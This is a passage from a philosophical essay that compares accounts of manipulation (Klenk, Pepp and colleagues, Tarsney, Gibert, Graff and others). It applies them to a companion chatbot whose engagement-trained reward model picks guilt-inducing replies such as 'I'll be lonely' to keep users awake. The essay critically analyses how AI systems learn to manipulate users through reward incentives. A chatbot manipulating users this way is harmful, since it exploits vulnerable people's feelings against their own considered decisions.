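| Mills | No, since the reason is good | No | Yes, if the guest takes the sigh for a good reason | Doubtful, since the guest is not taken in |
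| Gorin | Yes | Unclear, since his examples hide the motive | Yes | Yes, if the host ignores the guest's reasons |

Declaring the motive makes the most difference when the host talks about the rain. The guest can check the weather by looking out of the window, and once the motive is known there is little left to object to. Declaring it makes much less difference to the sigh, because the guest can feel guilty without being mistaken about what the host wants. Most accounts that don't require concealment therefore agree that the open sigh is manipulative, though they disagree about why.

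The same goes for companion apps. A companion that reminds a user about interview questions they had wanted to practise gives a reason the user can assess, even if its makers chose the reminder to prolong the conversation. The message about loneliness is in the same category as the sigh, even if a notice discloses the makers' motive.

### What is still wrong when the motive is known

Openness removes some wrongs, since the guest is no longer trusting someone who doesn't deserve it and can leave early or decline the next invitation. But the host still chose the sigh because it would work, and would have chosen it even if the guest had urgently needed to go home. Any benefit the guest gets from staying is therefore accidental. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

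This also helps to explain why an open guilt trip can be more insulting than a hidden one. The daughter knows that her mother recognises the matter is trivial and will use the guilt anyway. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but the daughter's complaint seems to be about how her mother is treating her, and it would make sense even if giving in did her no harm.

None of this means that open manipulation is always wrong, and Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Cohen's 2017 paper also argues that a duty not to tell falsehoods is stricter than a duty to make sure that other people reason well, because the second duty requires active help. This seems right for the shop with the cash discount, which has no obligation to teach its customers arithmetic. It is less convincing for guilt trips, because the host can avoid manipulating the guest by not sighing,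 which requires no active help.

### The objection that the target simply chose

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's point about weakness of will also applies to the guest. A guest who understands the sigh and stays has made a choice, and blaming the host the next day looks like an excuse.

Defenders of open manipulation should accept most of this. Cohen's own argument about adultery depends on it, since the seduced husband is responsible for what he did. But a person can choose and be manipulated at the same time. Othello, the standard example of a manipulated man, chooses to trust Iago and to act on what Iago tells him. The philosopher Sarah Buss notes that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice.

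One could answer that Othello chose without knowing the facts, while the guest knew them all. That difference probably makes the guest more responsible than Othello. But the objection then depends on what the guest knew, not on the fact that the guest chose. It succeeds only if knowing about an influence is enough to put a person back in charge of the decision, and the daughter's experience with her mother gives us reason to doubt that.

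The objection is much stronger when people want the influence. Cohen's couple enjoy their game and would be sorry if it stopped. A reader who stays up because of a cliffhanger wanted a gripping story and got one, much as customers of Barnhill's bakery wanted something that smelled good. Some users may also want a companion that begs them to stay, particularly if they asked for a clingy character. But agreeing to use an app after reading an honest notice is not the same as asking it for guilt trips, and the user who typed "goodnight" had just said they wanted to leave.

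## The view that manipulation is indifference to reasons, and whether a machine can manipulate

If the app in the "goodnight" example works like Chai's, nobody at the company wrote "I'll be lonely" or decided to send it. A reward model selected it because people tend to write back after messages like it. Most of the accounts so far focus on what a manipulator is trying to do, such as hide an aim or get someone to make a mistake. In this case, it is hard to say anyone was trying to do either.

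Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulators want to influence someone and use whatever works, without caring whether it shows that person a reason.

### Klenk's definition

In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
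2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The first condition excludes accidents. If a guest stays because the host happens to look tired, the host hasn't manipulated anyone. The second condition concerns how the host chose the method. A host who sighs because sighing keeps guests in their seats would do it whether or not they learned anything worth knowing from it.

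On this view, a manipulator can still care whether the person has good reasons. A parent who calls broccoli "little trees" because it gets the broccoli eaten may know that the child has good reason to eat it. Klenk counts such parents as manipulating their children, but suspects that this is often permissible.

This definition still requires the manipulator to have aims. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) accepts a function in place of an aim, since even simple artefacts have functions. Influence is then manipulative if it has the function of affecting people and the goal of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain the choice of means. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system has the function of keeping people watching, and whether an extremist video gives a viewer any reason to watch it doesn't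 affect the selection.

Chai's reward model scores a reply only by how likely the user is to continue the conversation. A good reason to stay and a guilt trip therefore get the same score if they are equally likely to get another message. On Klenk's view, this makes "I'll be lonely" manipulative, whatever the company intended.

### Why neither concealment nor malice is needed

Neither condition refers to what the target knows. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has no plans for children, knows exactly why the advertisements appear and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk also borrows a harsher case from Gorin, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. Without hiding the purpose, the other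 drinks in front of the alcoholic, offers them drinks and praises drunkenness until they relapse and lose the promotion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum said that friends who openly tempt you with martinis don't manipulate you, but that is harder to say about this colleague.

Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rely on examples of open manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman isn't manipulating a buyer who sees through this, even though he does exactly what he would do to a buyer who doesn't. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend too much on the target, and encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Susser and colleagues could partly answer this by calling the salesman's routine a manipulative practice.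 But they define such practices as ones that should be expected to result in hidden influence, so the answer doesn't cover tactics that most people see through.

Manipulation doesn't require malice either. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager isn't trying to make the pupils fall short of any ideal, which is what manipulators try to do on Noggle's 1996 account, and would presumably be just as pleased if they read up on nutrition and chose the salad for good reasons. Klenk makes a similar point about fraudsters, who want money and rarely want their victims to believe something false for its own sake.

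### Reasons used as a means

The definition is less clear about people who give good reasons because they are effective. Klenk thinks Gorin's politician, who argues soundly only in order to win, is probably manipulating the voters. But the earlier paper describes a typical manipulator as someone who would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. A politician whose voters respond only to sound arguments doesn't fit this description, because an unsound argument would have lost the election.

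Klenk therefore needs to say whether caring about reasons only as a means to something else is enough to avoid manipulation. If it is, the politician isn't manipulating anyone. If it isn't, a barrister who only wants to win manipulates the judge with every good argument, even though the judge knows that a barrister's job is to argue for one side.

Klenk suggests a practical test that avoids some of this difficulty. The test compares what the system produced with what it would have produced if its goal had been to reveal reasons to this user. A large difference is a sign of indifference. When the companion reminds a user about interview questions they wanted to practise, there may be no difference. At midnight, a system that aimed to reveal reasons might have written, "You've got work in the morning," which is very different from the companion's "I'll be lonely."

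### Intention and recklessness

Companies often test two versions of a web page on different visitors (A/B testing), and some software automatically keeps the version that performs better. Klenk imagines someone who uses this feature only to increase sales. The winning page contains a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. The person didn't intend to trick anybody and may not have looked at the page. It is hard to call this manipulation if manipulators must intend to trick people or cause mistakes.

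Marcia Baron's account handles this case better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Baron thinks a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and need only intend some result and be reckless about how to get it. The person running the test fits this description, because they wanted sales and didn't care how the winning page produced them.

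The makers of the companion app are in much the same position. They wanted longer conversations and used a reward model to select for whatever lengthened them. De Freitas and colleagues have found guilt trips in popular companion apps, so it is now a weak excuse to say that nobody could have guessed this method might favour such tactics.

Baron's account still needs a person with an aim, and that person can be hard to identify. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, has said that its makers aimed to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. Klenk points out that even with a statement this frank, the connection between anyone's intention and a particular influence on a particular user is tenuous.

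### Manipulation without intentions

The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson think an algorithm can itself be a manipulator. They summarise their argument in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), using an invented example about Instagram. An engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows far-right videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, to Americans of every political view. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this.

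Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making seems too broad. Because the definition doesn't require intention, it can explain why the horrified viewers seem to have been manipulated although the engineer wasn't trying to manipulate them. But it also covers cases like Daniel's. He has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The sight of the stranger has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

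Pepp and colleagues solve this by adding a condition. A feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why it is there. The algorithm meets the added condition, since it shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. The stranger's face does not, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger has it.

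The condition seems to pick out the right difference. Suppose a bar's advertising system learned that Daniel orders drinks after seeing photographs of people who look like his former partner, and began to show him more of them. He might see the same face, but now the system would be showing it to him because seeing it leads him to order drinks.

On this account, whether a message is manipulative depends partly on how it came to be produced. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system might become manipulative without its designers intending it. It might imitate manipulation in the human writing it was trained on, or it might learn to manipulate because doing so improves its score. A language model that wrote "I'll be lonely" only because lonely characters in novels talk like that would not meet Pepp and colleagues' condition. It would meet the condition if training with a reward model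 then favoured the line because guilt keeps people typing. Outsiders can't tell from the message which of these happened, although training experiments can test whether such selection occurs.

The account also depends on what "bypass" means. If it means working without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, few tactics qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya would. The user at midnight deliberates and recognises the guilt trip, but stays anyway. Pepp and colleagues sometimes write of "bypassing or subverting" rational decision-making, and "subverting" fits this user better. Their comparison with what viewers would rationally have chosen also fits, since the user stays forty minutes longer than they think wise.

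### Four dimensions of manipulation by AI

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wanted a notion of manipulation that researchers could measure in AI systems. They didn't settle on a single definition, but described four dimensions that a definition might use:

- Incentive: the behaviour would increase the reward, or reduce the loss, that the system receives during training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
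- Covertness: the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the extent to which the behaviour affects users for the worse.

To find incentives, they recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what. A system has an incentive to control something if that thing lies on a path from the system's actions to its reward. In the "goodnight" example, the path runs from the system's reply to the user's guilt, then to another message, then to a higher reward. The system therefore has an incentive to make the user feel guilty, although it might never learn to do so.

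Intent is harder to establish. One proposed test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose users started closing the app whenever the companion sounded lonely. A fixed model would still sound lonely, but retraining it on the new conversations would probably change its behaviour. Any intent therefore seems to lie more in the training process than in the finished model.

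The message does some harm if the user would have been better off without it, and losing sleep before work suggests they would have been. But the answer depends on the comparison, since a lonely user might be worse off than if the app had replied "Sleep well" and still better off than if they didn't have the app.

Covertness causes the most trouble. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The user at midnight knows about the guilt trip and doesn't welcome it, so by this reasoning the app has coerced someone who could have closed it without penalty. Bělohrad's view had the same problem.

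### Tarsney's test

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, does not require manipulation to be covert or intentional. He thinks that advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. He also doubts that it helps to ask whether a system acts *as if* it had intentions, because its behaviour might fit no coherent set of goals and still push people in a consistent direction.

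Tarsney defines manipulation only by its effects. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, the person has been shown all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think for a choice of that difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. To endorse a choice is to judge it appropriate for oneself in one's actual circumstances.

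The conditions are modest because Tarsney wants researchers to be able to create them, at least roughly, and see what people choose. He also wants to avoid paternalism. If systems were judged by what is really good for people, they might be free to hide the side effects of vaccines or exaggerate the benefits of exercise.

Without the message, the user would have gone to sleep, and the message tends to make them stay up. Under the test, the message is manipulative if the user, with the facts and time to think, would regard staying up as worse. That seems likely, since the user had already decided to sleep. But the same words might not manipulate someone who had a free morning and would be glad of the conversation.

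Tarsney proposes this as a deliberately strict standard for AI. People tolerate a lot of mild manipulation and deception from each other. Lawyers profess confidence in weak cases, and advertisers mention the award their car won but not the better one that went to a competitor. We tolerate this partly because we expect it and can allow for it, and partly because people are similar enough in ability that nobody can gain too much from it. But AI systems can address millions of people individually and may become more persuasive than any human, and people may trust them in ways that make them hard to check. Tarsney admits he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route him past particular restaurants. A companion app has a similar advantage over a clingy friend because it can be refined on millions of people.

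The definition has some odd results, which are easier to see by comparing the "goodnight" reply with three other messages. The first is the reminder about interview questions, which the system also sends because it prolongs conversations. The second comes from a health assistant that Klenk imagines telling a user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." We can suppose that its makers chose this line because it improves people's diets. The third is a wrong bus time that an app gives by mistake.

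| Is it manipulative? | Klenk | Pepp and colleagues | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be lonely" | Yes | Yes, if guilt bypasses or subverts rational decision-making | Yes, if the user would on reflection prefer to sleep |
| Interview reminder | Yes, unless caring about reasons as a means is enough | No | Only if the user would on reflection prefer to sleep |
| "You should be ashamed" | Yes | Yes, if shame bypasses or subverts rational decision-making | No, if the user would on reflection prefer to eat better |
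| Wrong bus time | No | No | Yes, if it makes the user miss the bus |

Hardly anyone would call giving someone the wrong bus time manipulative. Tarsney is willing to use the word that broadly because the aim is to protect people from bad effects, whatever their source. It is harder to accept that shaming people is fine whenever it pushes them in a direction they would endorse. Tarsney's test seems better suited to measuring how badly a system serves its users than to determining whether it manipulates them.

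### Whether indifference takes in too much

A songwriter picks a minor chord because it makes listeners sad. A comedian pauses before the last word because the pause gets a bigger laugh, and a café owner paints the walls a warm colour so that people will linger. All three aim to affect people and choose a means because it works, so they seem to meet both of Klenk's conditions.

Even wearing a suit to a job interview is a problem for Klenk's view. Klenk agrees that it doesn't look like manipulation, but many applicants do it simply because suits impress interviewers. Klenk could say that the suit shows the interviewer something relevant, such as that the applicant takes the job seriously. That may be true, but it often isn't why the applicant wore it.

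In his main reply, Klenk accepts that manipulation is common, including in much of ordinary commerce, but denies that the word implies wrongdoing. This is consistent, but it makes a charge of manipulation much less serious. If a café's wall paint is also manipulative, a critic of the companion app must still explain what is wrong with the app's kind of manipulation, or accept, as some philosophers argue, that manipulation is the wrong charge.

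Klenk can also reply with his point that people often have good reasons for feelings and actions they haven't thought about. A comedian who chooses a line because it is funny gives the audience a good reason to laugh, even though nobody deliberates about it. Canned laughter gives them no such reason. A song can similarly help people see why something is sad. This reply would keep a lot of art and humour from counting as manipulation, though probably not the café's walls.

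The other accounts exclude these cases in different ways. Pepp and colleagues can say that music needn't bypass anyone's rational decision-making, particularly when people have chosen to listen to it. Tarsney's test excludes comedy because most people would endorse an evening at a comedy club. Carroll and colleagues mention consent. Someone might ask a recommender system to get them to study more mathematics, and a tutoring program that had no influence on its students would be useless.

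The problem of breadth is most serious for AI. In 2022, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them could not grasp cause and effect, let alone what makes something a reason. That argument is less convincing now that language models can set out the reasons for and against staying up late. Klenk has also acknowledged that counting every generative AI system as manipulative would be unhelpful, because it would leave no way to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

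An AI system may be able to give reasons without having been selected for giving them. A developer could reward a companion chatbot for replies that users still think helpful the next day, or for how long users keep typing. Klenk's view that manipulation is indifference to reasons explains why this choice matters. The view is more useful for examining how a company trains its system than for judging every sentence the system produces.

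### Who is responsible

None of these writers lets a company escape responsibility by blaming its algorithm, even if an algorithm can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator but place the duty of precaution on the company that releases it. Similarly, a dog owner can be at fault for a bite without having wanted the dog to bite anyone. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for safety even if one can attribute intent to their systems.

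On Baron's account, the recklessness lies with the people who chose the goal. Klenk's view can apply to both those people and the system, because a company can use a recommender manipulatively and the recommender can itself function manipulatively. Klenk also separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he argues that people have been manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour, and that technology can make such injustices possible. On this view, a user could have a complaint even if nobody had acted manipulatively.

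Tarsney's definition concerns only what a statement does to people, so it doesn't settle who is to blame. Tarsney proposes duties that don't depend on blame. People who publish AI-generated content would have to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output, and separate AI systems would add context to misleading statements. These measures might help someone who lacks information, but they would do less for the user at midnight, who already knows what the message is for.

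The accounts differ most about a company that doesn't yet know what its system has learned. Once its staff have read the goodbye messages and seen that guilt keeps people talking, they are at least reckless if they leave the reward model as it is, and on Baron's account recklessness is enough to make them manipulators.

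## The view that manipulation is the wrong charge

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. If that doubt is correct, calling a company's staff manipulators doesn't show that they have wronged anybody. Others think that engagement-optimised systems do wrong their users, but that "manipulation" is a poor description of the wrong. Defenders of these systems reply that users stay because they want to.

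### Manipulation in ordinary life

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive each other have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. The first is that manipulators usually rely on their targets' ability to choose, so they don't take it away. The second is that autonomous people would have no reason to reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People falling for each other often hide their doubts and time their messages for effect, and few would prefer full disclosure.

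The first part of the argument works only if autonomy is just the ability to choose, but one could also count the ability to achieve the ends one has chosen. The user who typed "goodnight" could still choose, but guilt made it harder to carry out a decision they had already made. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, also disagree with Buss about how far autonomy can explain what is wrong with deception. The second part shows only that people would accept some manipulation. Someone might enjoy coyness in a lover and still object to it from a company that earns more the longer they talk.

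In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) takes the opposite view to Buss and puts manipulation in the same class as lies and paternalistic coercion. On this view, all three insult people's dignity, fail to respect their autonomy and displace their choices about their own lives. A regulator who agreed with Buss could still restrict guilt trips by companion apps, but would have to justify the restriction on grounds other than lost autonomy, such as harm to users.

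Shlomo Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is not typically bad, and that it seems bad only because people have the worst examples in mind. He also denies that anyone can define it by necessary and sufficient conditions. He considers it a cluster concept, meaning that cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble typical ones. In his view, the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together.

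The more of certain features an influence has, the better the metaphor fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way, getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. The "goodnight" message exploits a vulnerability and has an effect the user didn't want, but it is fairly transparent to this user, and perhaps nobody intended it. Cohen could therefore call it manipulative to a degree without saying exactly where manipulation begins.

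This is a sensible way to treat such a loosely used word, but it would be awkward in a statute. A company needs to know whether it may send a message, and how closely the message resembles Iago's conduct wouldn't tell it that. The feature about expectations also creates an odd incentive, since guilt-inducing goodbyes would count as less manipulative as more apps used them. A regulator could avoid both problems by prohibiting particular features, such as exploiting a vulnerability the system has detected, and leaving the word "manipulation" out of the rule. Anne Barnhill has similarly suggested that applied ethicists isolate the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

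Cohen's point that small manipulations ease social life does little to excuse the app. A host who flatters a shy guest makes the evening easier for everyone. The app's message doesn't ease any awkwardness, because the user had already said goodnight and nobody would have been offended if the conversation had ended there.

### Whether some other right must be involved

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. In her view, when it is wrong, it is wrong because it influences someone's practical reasoning in a way that infringes some other right they have. Parmer describes Gibert's examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for sweaters and ties. A lawyer calls a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent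 for playing it safe, to goad him into taking bad risks. Each makes somebody reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even slightly wrong. If she is right, making people reason worse can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

Gibert would ask which right the companion app had infringed. If the app used what the user once said about leaving a sick parent alone, the user might have a right that it not use their confidences this way. If the user believed the companion was lonely, they might have a right not to be misled. But the user in the original example believes nothing false, and the message need not draw on anything they confided. They could claim a right to leave without interference, but the app did nothing to stop them from closing it.

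Parmer doubts that Gibert's examples are as innocent as she thinks, since people disagree about what lawyers and athletes may do to win. Even if the examples are innocent, manipulation might still be wrong by default. Locking people up is wrong by default, but arresting a hostage taker doesn't call for an apology. A game's conventions can also suspend the default, because players and spectators benefit from a contest that allows taunting.

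This seems a better explanation of the basketball case than Gibert's, and it doesn't excuse the companion app. A user who says goodnight has not entered a contest over when they will go to bed. Shoppers and salespeople may have such a convention, since they expect some gamesmanship from each other, but it would be strange to find one in a product sold as a friend.

Parmer also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights her view depends on. In one of her cases, Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested, so that Molly can date him herself. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer replies that adding a right whenever a case needs one is ad hoc, and that it would be hard to devise a theory that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating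 them. People also often complain of being manipulated, and Gibert would have to explain why so many of them misdescribe what happened to them.

Massimo Renzo, another critic of Gibert, offers an account of what is wrong with manipulation itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, manipulators intentionally exploit people's capacity to act for reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This is a special way of using someone as a means. By sighing, the host uses the guest's readiness to respond to loneliness, normally a good trait, for the host's own purposes. Renzo thinks manipulators use people this way even when they act for the target's own good, because they still impose an end and don't leave the target free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

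If this is correct, the user at midnight has a complaint that doesn't depend on privacy or false belief. Gibert could answer that Renzo has merely identified another right, not to have one's agency used in this way. The disagreement would then be partly about words, but it would still matter in practice. Under Gibert's view, a regulator could ignore the definition of manipulation and enforce a list of more specific rights, and an open guilt trip would be lawful unless the list covered it. Sunstein's proposal for a legal right against manipulation would fill this gap. He thinks an approximate definition is enough, as long as it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

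### Wrongs without a manipulator

Renzo's account requires an intention, which is hard to find when a system has learned for itself what keeps people talking. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks that critics of social media should stop relying on the charge of manipulation for this reason.

Graff imagines a woman, Alice, who uses a social network called Sharely. One evening it shows her photographs of friends at parties, and she begins to feel dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing photographs like these, particularly in the evening.

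Graff considers three places to look for a manipulative intention. The first is the company, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions apart from those of their members. It is also hard to infer an intention from what a company says and does, because companies control their statements carefully and an intention to make money isn't in itself an intention to manipulate. The second is the staff, but a company can do harm that was foreseeable for the organisation as a whole but not for any one employee. The third is the algorithm, but the claim that algorithms have intentions is so controversial that critics would be unwise to depend on it.

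Definitions such as Klenk's and that of Pepp and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't require an intention to manipulate. Graff broadly agrees with Pepp and colleagues, but objects that their test depends on explaining why a system acted as it did, which is often impossible for a complex neural network. This objection is weaker for a chatbot like Chai's, because its reward model is known to have been trained to predict whether users would write again, even if nobody knows how it arrived at its scores.

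Graff proposes the "autonomy risk view" in place of the charge of manipulation. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless other considerations outweigh this. The wrong is a kind of negligence. If a badly maintained building collapses on its tenants, the housing company is at fault whatever it intended, and exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if none of them develops cancer. Graff takes no position on whether such influence should also be called manipulation.

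For Graff, autonomy requires being able to act for good reasons, and also acting for reasons that fit one's own commitments and plans. The second requirement most distinguishes this view from the others. Suppose Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. One concert would hardly matter, but if Sharely draws her away whenever she feels insecure, she may never learn any. Telling her why she sees the advertisements might not help. Graff imagines a notice saying that her activity "indicates an interest in spending your evenings more actively". Alice might agree with this and have a good reason to go out, yet still be drifting away from what she had decided to do with her time. One can read the right in Graff's title as a claim not to be diverted from one's own commitments and plans in this way.

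The main difficulty is that many things put autonomy at some risk. A pub that opens next door to Alice might also keep her from her French, and its owner could have chosen not to open it. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the concern is influence likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Graff considers social media algorithms especially risky because, unlike a pub, they can detect passing moods from small signs such as cursor movements, and will exploit any mood that improves their score. But Graff gives examples of the risk rather than a full review of the evidence, and acknowledges that some of the research, such as that on social media and self-esteem, is somewhat inconclusive.

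On this view, regulating engagement would be more like enforcing building safety than prosecuting fraud. A regulator could ask what risks the company should have foreseen and what it did about them, without having to prove that anyone meant to exploit Alice or that how she spent a particular evening was not her own choice. Graff doesn't offer a precise test, and treats features such as mood detection as warning signs that justify an investigation. The same approach could apply to companion apps. But it may be too lenient towards a company that has read its chatbot's goodbye messages and left the system unchanged, because "negligence" understates what that company has done.

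### Small effects on many people

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, raise a different doubt. They discuss the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with messages or content meant to change their behaviour. They accept that this can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden, because many of our weaknesses affect us even when we know about them. But they think most of this manipulation is not very serious for any one person. Its seriousness depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much worse the resulting choice is. Online advertising seldom changes a given person's mind, and the usual harm is a slightly worse purchase or more time at a screen than the person thinks wise.

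The same influence raises a different problem when it reaches millions of people. Benn and Lazar call influence on this scale "stochastic manipulation". If a campaign changes one vote in two hundred, it has controlled hardly anyone, but it may have decided a close election. The wrong to each voter is small, and we should worry more that a few people have so much power over everyone else. The suspicion of such influence also does damage, because people tend to think others are more easily influenced than themselves, and it is hard to deliberate with someone whose opinions seem to come from an algorithm.

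Benn and Lazar distinguish "interactional" criticism, which concerns what one party does to another, from "structural" criticism, which concerns the resulting distribution of power, knowledge and resources. They conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, because companies have acquired a kind of power over the public that nobody authorised. In their view, no individual has a right to a particular distribution of this power, so a society has to decide together how to distribute it.

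This is convincing about elections, but less so about the companion app. The low success rates that Benn and Lazar cite come mostly from advertising, where a stranger tries to sell something to someone busy with something else. Choosing replies by predicted engagement made conversations on Chai's app much longer. A user who loses forty minutes of sleep several nights a week has a serious personal complaint, separate from any concern about the distribution of power.

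The structural argument still adds something, because even if every user were content, one company could change when millions of people go to sleep by adjusting a reward model, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing. A regulator who took this seriously would spend less time judging individual messages. It would require companies to give outsiders access to their data and experiments, and would want the public to have some say in what the systems optimise.

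### The defence from choice

Defenders of engagement optimisation can reject all these charges with one argument, that people show they want the app by opening it every day when they could delete it in seconds. On this view, critics who speak of manipulation simply dislike how other people spend their evenings and present that dislike as a moral objection.

The strongest form of this view is that outsiders can't easily judge what is good for someone else. Someone who lives alone and works irregular hours may get more from forty minutes of conversation than from forty minutes of sleep. Asking people doesn't settle the matter either, because telling a researcher that one ought to use one's phone less takes no effort, while staying on the app takes time and sometimes money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related complaint by Sarah Skwire about *Phishing for Phools*, a book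 by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire suggests that they call marketing manipulative because it leads to choices they consider irrational, and that this shows "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than they are. Whether or not her criticism is fair to the book, an unwise choice doesn't prove that someone was manipulated.

The argument wrongly assumes that a person's behaviour always points to the same preference. The user at midnight stayed for forty minutes, but also typed "goodnight" and may have set an alarm. Staying and saying goodnight are both behaviour, so anyone who claims that only staying reveals what the user wants needs a further reason to trust it more. People also act against their own judgement. Someone who has tried to give up smoking six times and lights a cigarette has shown that they wanted it at that moment, but hardly that they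 think smoking is best for them.

When a company has trained a system to keep people typing, the fact that they do so shows only that the training worked, not that they value the result.

None of this requires disapproving of anyone's tastes. Graff describes a donor who has thought for a long time about where to give a limited amount of money and has chosen the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the donor may give the money to famine relief instead. A critic can think famine relief is a good cause and still object, because the donor's own judgement sets the standard, and the acquaintance has made it harder for the donor to act on a considered decision.

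That standard has limits. People's considered judgements can be mistaken or adopted from others, and a user who regrets a late night the next morning may have forgotten how much the companionship meant at the time. Some users will look back and be glad they stayed, so they have no complaint of this kind. The reply to the defence from choice therefore shows only that people's use can conflict with their considered judgement, and how often it does is a question for evidence. A regulator who accepted the defence would make sure that users could leave easily and otherwise not intervene. One who accepted the reply would also want companies to find out what users think of their use the next day, and would not accept hours of use as a substitute.

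## What it means to reduce someone's rational agency

The user who types "goodnight" and then stays for forty minutes could have closed the app at any moment, so if they have lost something, it isn't the freedom to leave. In *The Morality of Freedom*, the philosopher Joseph Raz writes that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

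Pressure does take away some options, so this isn't quite right. When Irving lets Tonya know that he will sulk if she refuses, she can no longer refuse and keep him friendly. The companion app similarly takes away the option of leaving without a reproach. But that loss is small, and it hardly explains why someone who had decided to sleep is still awake at 12:40 a.m. Raz's remark suggests looking at how the user decided. It is hard to say what can go wrong in that process when the user sees exactly what the app is doing.

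Rational agency is the capacity to notice one's reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Gorin lists the abilities involved more fully, from revising one's beliefs logically to acting on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do. An influence can interfere with any of these abilities even when the target has the facts right.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks until she gives his wish for Chinese food more weight than their arrangement allows. She already knew what he wanted, so his sulking changes only how much weight she gives it. In one of Gorin's cases, two people are on their way to a play when one triggers the other's compulsion to check the stove. The second person turns back despite having decided to go. The user at midnight also fails to carry out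 a decision.

An influence reduces someone's rational agency if it makes them worse at noticing, weighing or acting on their reasons than they would have been without it. The effect may last for one decision or for years.

### Turning agency against its owner

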